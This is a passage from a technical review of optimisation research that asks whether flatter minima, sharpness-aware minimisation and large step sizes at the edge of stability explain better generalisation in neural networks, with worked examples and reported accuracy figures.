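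SAM alone produced much flatter networks, but they continued to memorise the training data rather than generalise. Weight decay alone led to generalisation, and adding SAM cut the number of passes through the data by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step needs two gradient computations, so the saving in computation is closer to a factor of two. In these tasks, flatness wasn't sufficient for generalisation, but something about SAM sped up the generalisation that weight decay made possible.

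A small model in the same paper shows how a memorising network can be as flat as a generalising one. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one ReLU unit for each training example, while the generalising network has one for each of the four combinations of the first two numbers. Harwani proves that, at equal scale, both have the same Hessian trace, but the generalising network has smaller weights if there are enough training examples. With $d=10$, 100 examples and a scale of 1, the trace is 12 for both, but the squared weight norm is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one.

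Measured by the top eigenvalue, the memorising network even appears flatter than the generalising one. Each example in the memorising network uses its own weights, so the trace splits evenly into 100 eigenvalues of 0.12. In the generalising network, many examples share a unit, and their curvatures add up to a top eigenvalue of about 1.

This makes Harwani's explanation for the speed-up incomplete. To a first approximation, SAM becomes unstable when $S(1+\gamma S)$ exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\gamma$ is positive and grows with $\rho$. With $\eta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.02$, the limit is 40, so a solution with sharpness 30 is stable for gradient descent but unstable for SAM, because $30\times1.6=48$. Harwani proves that some memorising solutions are stable for gradient descent but not for SAM. But at equal scale the generalising network in the example is sharper, so SAM would leave it first. The theory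 would also have to show that training reaches a generalising solution that is stable for SAM.

### What large steps do at the edge

Large steps can improve generalisation even if the lower sharpness that comes with them isn't the cause. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites a suggestion by Ahn and colleagues that networks may need large steps to learn certain functions. In their 2023 paper, Ahn and colleagues studied threshold neurons, which output zero until their input passes a cutoff. They proved that gradient descent fails to learn these neurons in simplified two-layer models if the step size is below a critical value.

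A threshold can remove noise. Suppose an input has 100 entries, one of which carries a signal of size 3, while the rest contain noise between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. Units with a threshold of 1 pass on the signal and block all the noise, whereas ReLU units without a threshold let half of the noise through. A network that learns the threshold could generalise better because it computes a better function, and its lower sharpness might be a side effect of the steps needed to learn the threshold.

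#### Accuracy beyond the stability limit

In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) trained 235 fully connected networks on clothing images and 120 small VGGs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. All the networks fitted more than 99.99% of the training images. Average accuracy on new images hardly changed with step size while training was stable, rose once the step size passed the stability limit, and fell when the steps became extremely large.

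Accuracy also tended to increase with step size on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The augmented dataset in the table has ten altered versions of each image, fixed in advance, so training remains free of random noise.

| Network and training data | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=0.4$ | $\eta=1.6$ | $\eta=3.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 70.5% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| VGG-19, augmented CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
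| ResNet-20, augmented CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 87.3% |

Wang and Roberts did not compute the stability limits for these networks, so the table shows a benefit from larger steps but not whether it comes from crossing the limit. Training diverged at $\eta=6.4$.

They attribute the benefit to repeated instabilities, during which the sharpest directions rotate and the weights move to flatter regions. Some of this flattening remained after they switched from a large step size to a small one. Networks trained for longer at the large step size reached a lower sharpness after the switch, and most of the flatter networks were more accurate. But when they kept the step size the same and varied only the initial weights, the flatter networks were not always better. They conclude that flatness may not be the cause of better generalisation.

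Normalisation probably explains much of the apparent conflict between Wang and Roberts's VGG results and the levelling off that Kaur and colleagues saw with large minibatches. Wang and Roberts used a form of batch normalisation in their VGGs, and Kaur and colleagues also found that larger steps improved large-batch accuracy once they added batch normalisation.

#### Small weights or low sharpness

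*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* describes a cost of the extra flatness. Its experiments compare full-batch runs that start from the same weights and stop at the same training loss, but use different step sizes. If $s_{\mathrm{GF}}$ is the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path up to that loss, the results change at

$$\eta_c = \frac{2}{s_{\mathrm{GF}}}.$$

Below this step size, the final sharpness and the size of the weights hardly depend on $\eta$. Above it, the sharpness falls roughly as $2/\eta$ while the sum of the absolute values of the weights grows.

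A model with one training example shows why the two goals can conflict. Let the output be $w_1^2x_1 + w_2^2x_2$, with inputs $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ and a target of 2. Fitting the target with only the stronger input requires $w_1^2=1$ and gives a sharpness of $4w_1^2x_1^2=16$. Fitting it with only the weaker input requires $w_2^2=2$ and gives a sharpness of 8. This second solution is the flattest, but it has twice the squared weight norm of the first and relies entirely on the weaker input, which isn't necessarily a better guide to new data. For a regression task with this kind of model, the paper proves that neither the smallest weights nor the lowest sharpness gives the lowest expected error.

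In the network experiments, raising the step size somewhat above $\eta_c$ always lowered the test loss. In some settings, such as 5,000 handwritten digits with squared loss, the test loss rose again at still larger step sizes, so an intermediate step size was best. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, the test loss did not rise again.

#### Which examples benefit

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that averaging over all examples hides opposite effects. They trained a fully connected network to tell cars from trucks, using full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. When the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, they made two copies of the run. One kept the same step size and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other used half the step size and was stable until its sharpness reached the new limit.

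They tracked four groups of 50 images and compared the copies at equal values of the number of steps times $\eta$. At the edge, the network learned faster on images they had pushed far from the typical image of their class, and on typical images with deliberately wrong labels. It learned more slowly on typical images with correct labels and on images near the boundary between the classes.

The sharpness penalty in the central flow helps explain this. It adds a push of $-(\alpha/\beta)\nabla S$, where $\alpha$ is again the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness and $\beta=\|\nabla S\|^2$. If $\ell_k$ is the average loss of group $k$, this push changes it at the rate

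$$-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\langle\nabla \ell_k, \nabla S\rangle.$$

The push toward lower sharpness helps a group if moving in that direction also lowers the group's loss. For the training loss as a whole, the same formula gives $+\alpha^2/\beta$, a slowdown, so the push can't help every group at once.

Two further experiments support this account. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the unusual images in random directions instead of a shared one, the images' gradients no longer lined up with the sharpest direction and most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradients of the unusual images shrank as the network became confident about them. The advantage remained only for the mislabelled images, and learning wrong labels faster is unlikely to improve generalisation.

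Whether the edge helps on new data may thus depend on which examples dominate the sharpest direction. In a test on images of cats and dogs, staying at the edge made the network more resistant to deliberately altered images near the class boundary when boundary examples dominated that direction, and less resistant when unusual images dominated it. The test used a single random seed, and in other experiments the selective effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

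### Correlation, cause or general law

The best-supported claim is that flatness correlates with better generalisation within one setup. This holds across step sizes in small-batch training, across batch sizes, and among ResNets trained with the same augmentation. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) adds a case in which a close upper bound on the top eigenvalue was associated with test performance. Such a correlation can help in choosing between similar runs, but it may not hold if the architecture, data or regularisation changes.

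The evidence for a causal effect is weaker. Larger steps and SAM can both improve generalisation and usually lower the top eigenvalue, but they also change the weights and the learned function. A convincing test would lower curvature while keeping the training error, weight size and the features the network uses as constant as possible. Harwani's result shows that flatness isn't sufficient for generalisation in grokking, but it doesn't rule out a contribution elsewhere.

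Rescaling rules out a general law that flatter networks generalise better when flatness is measured by the top eigenvalue, and tests of corrected measures also count against such a law. Cheng and colleagues have had more success by combining sharpness with a measure of the network's complexity. They predict that if one of two networks is both flatter and simpler, it will have the smaller gap between test and training loss, and they count how often this fails. With suitable measures, the prediction held up well across a wide range of architectures, datasets and training methods, though some settings remained unexplained.

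In their study, the size of the perturbation mattered more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. Sharpness measured over larger perturbations often explained generalisation much better than curvature at a single point, which sometimes failed to explain it at all. Gradient descent's stability limit directly constrains only the curvature at a point, so knowing that a network's top eigenvalue is exactly $2/\eta$ may not help much in predicting how it will do on new data.
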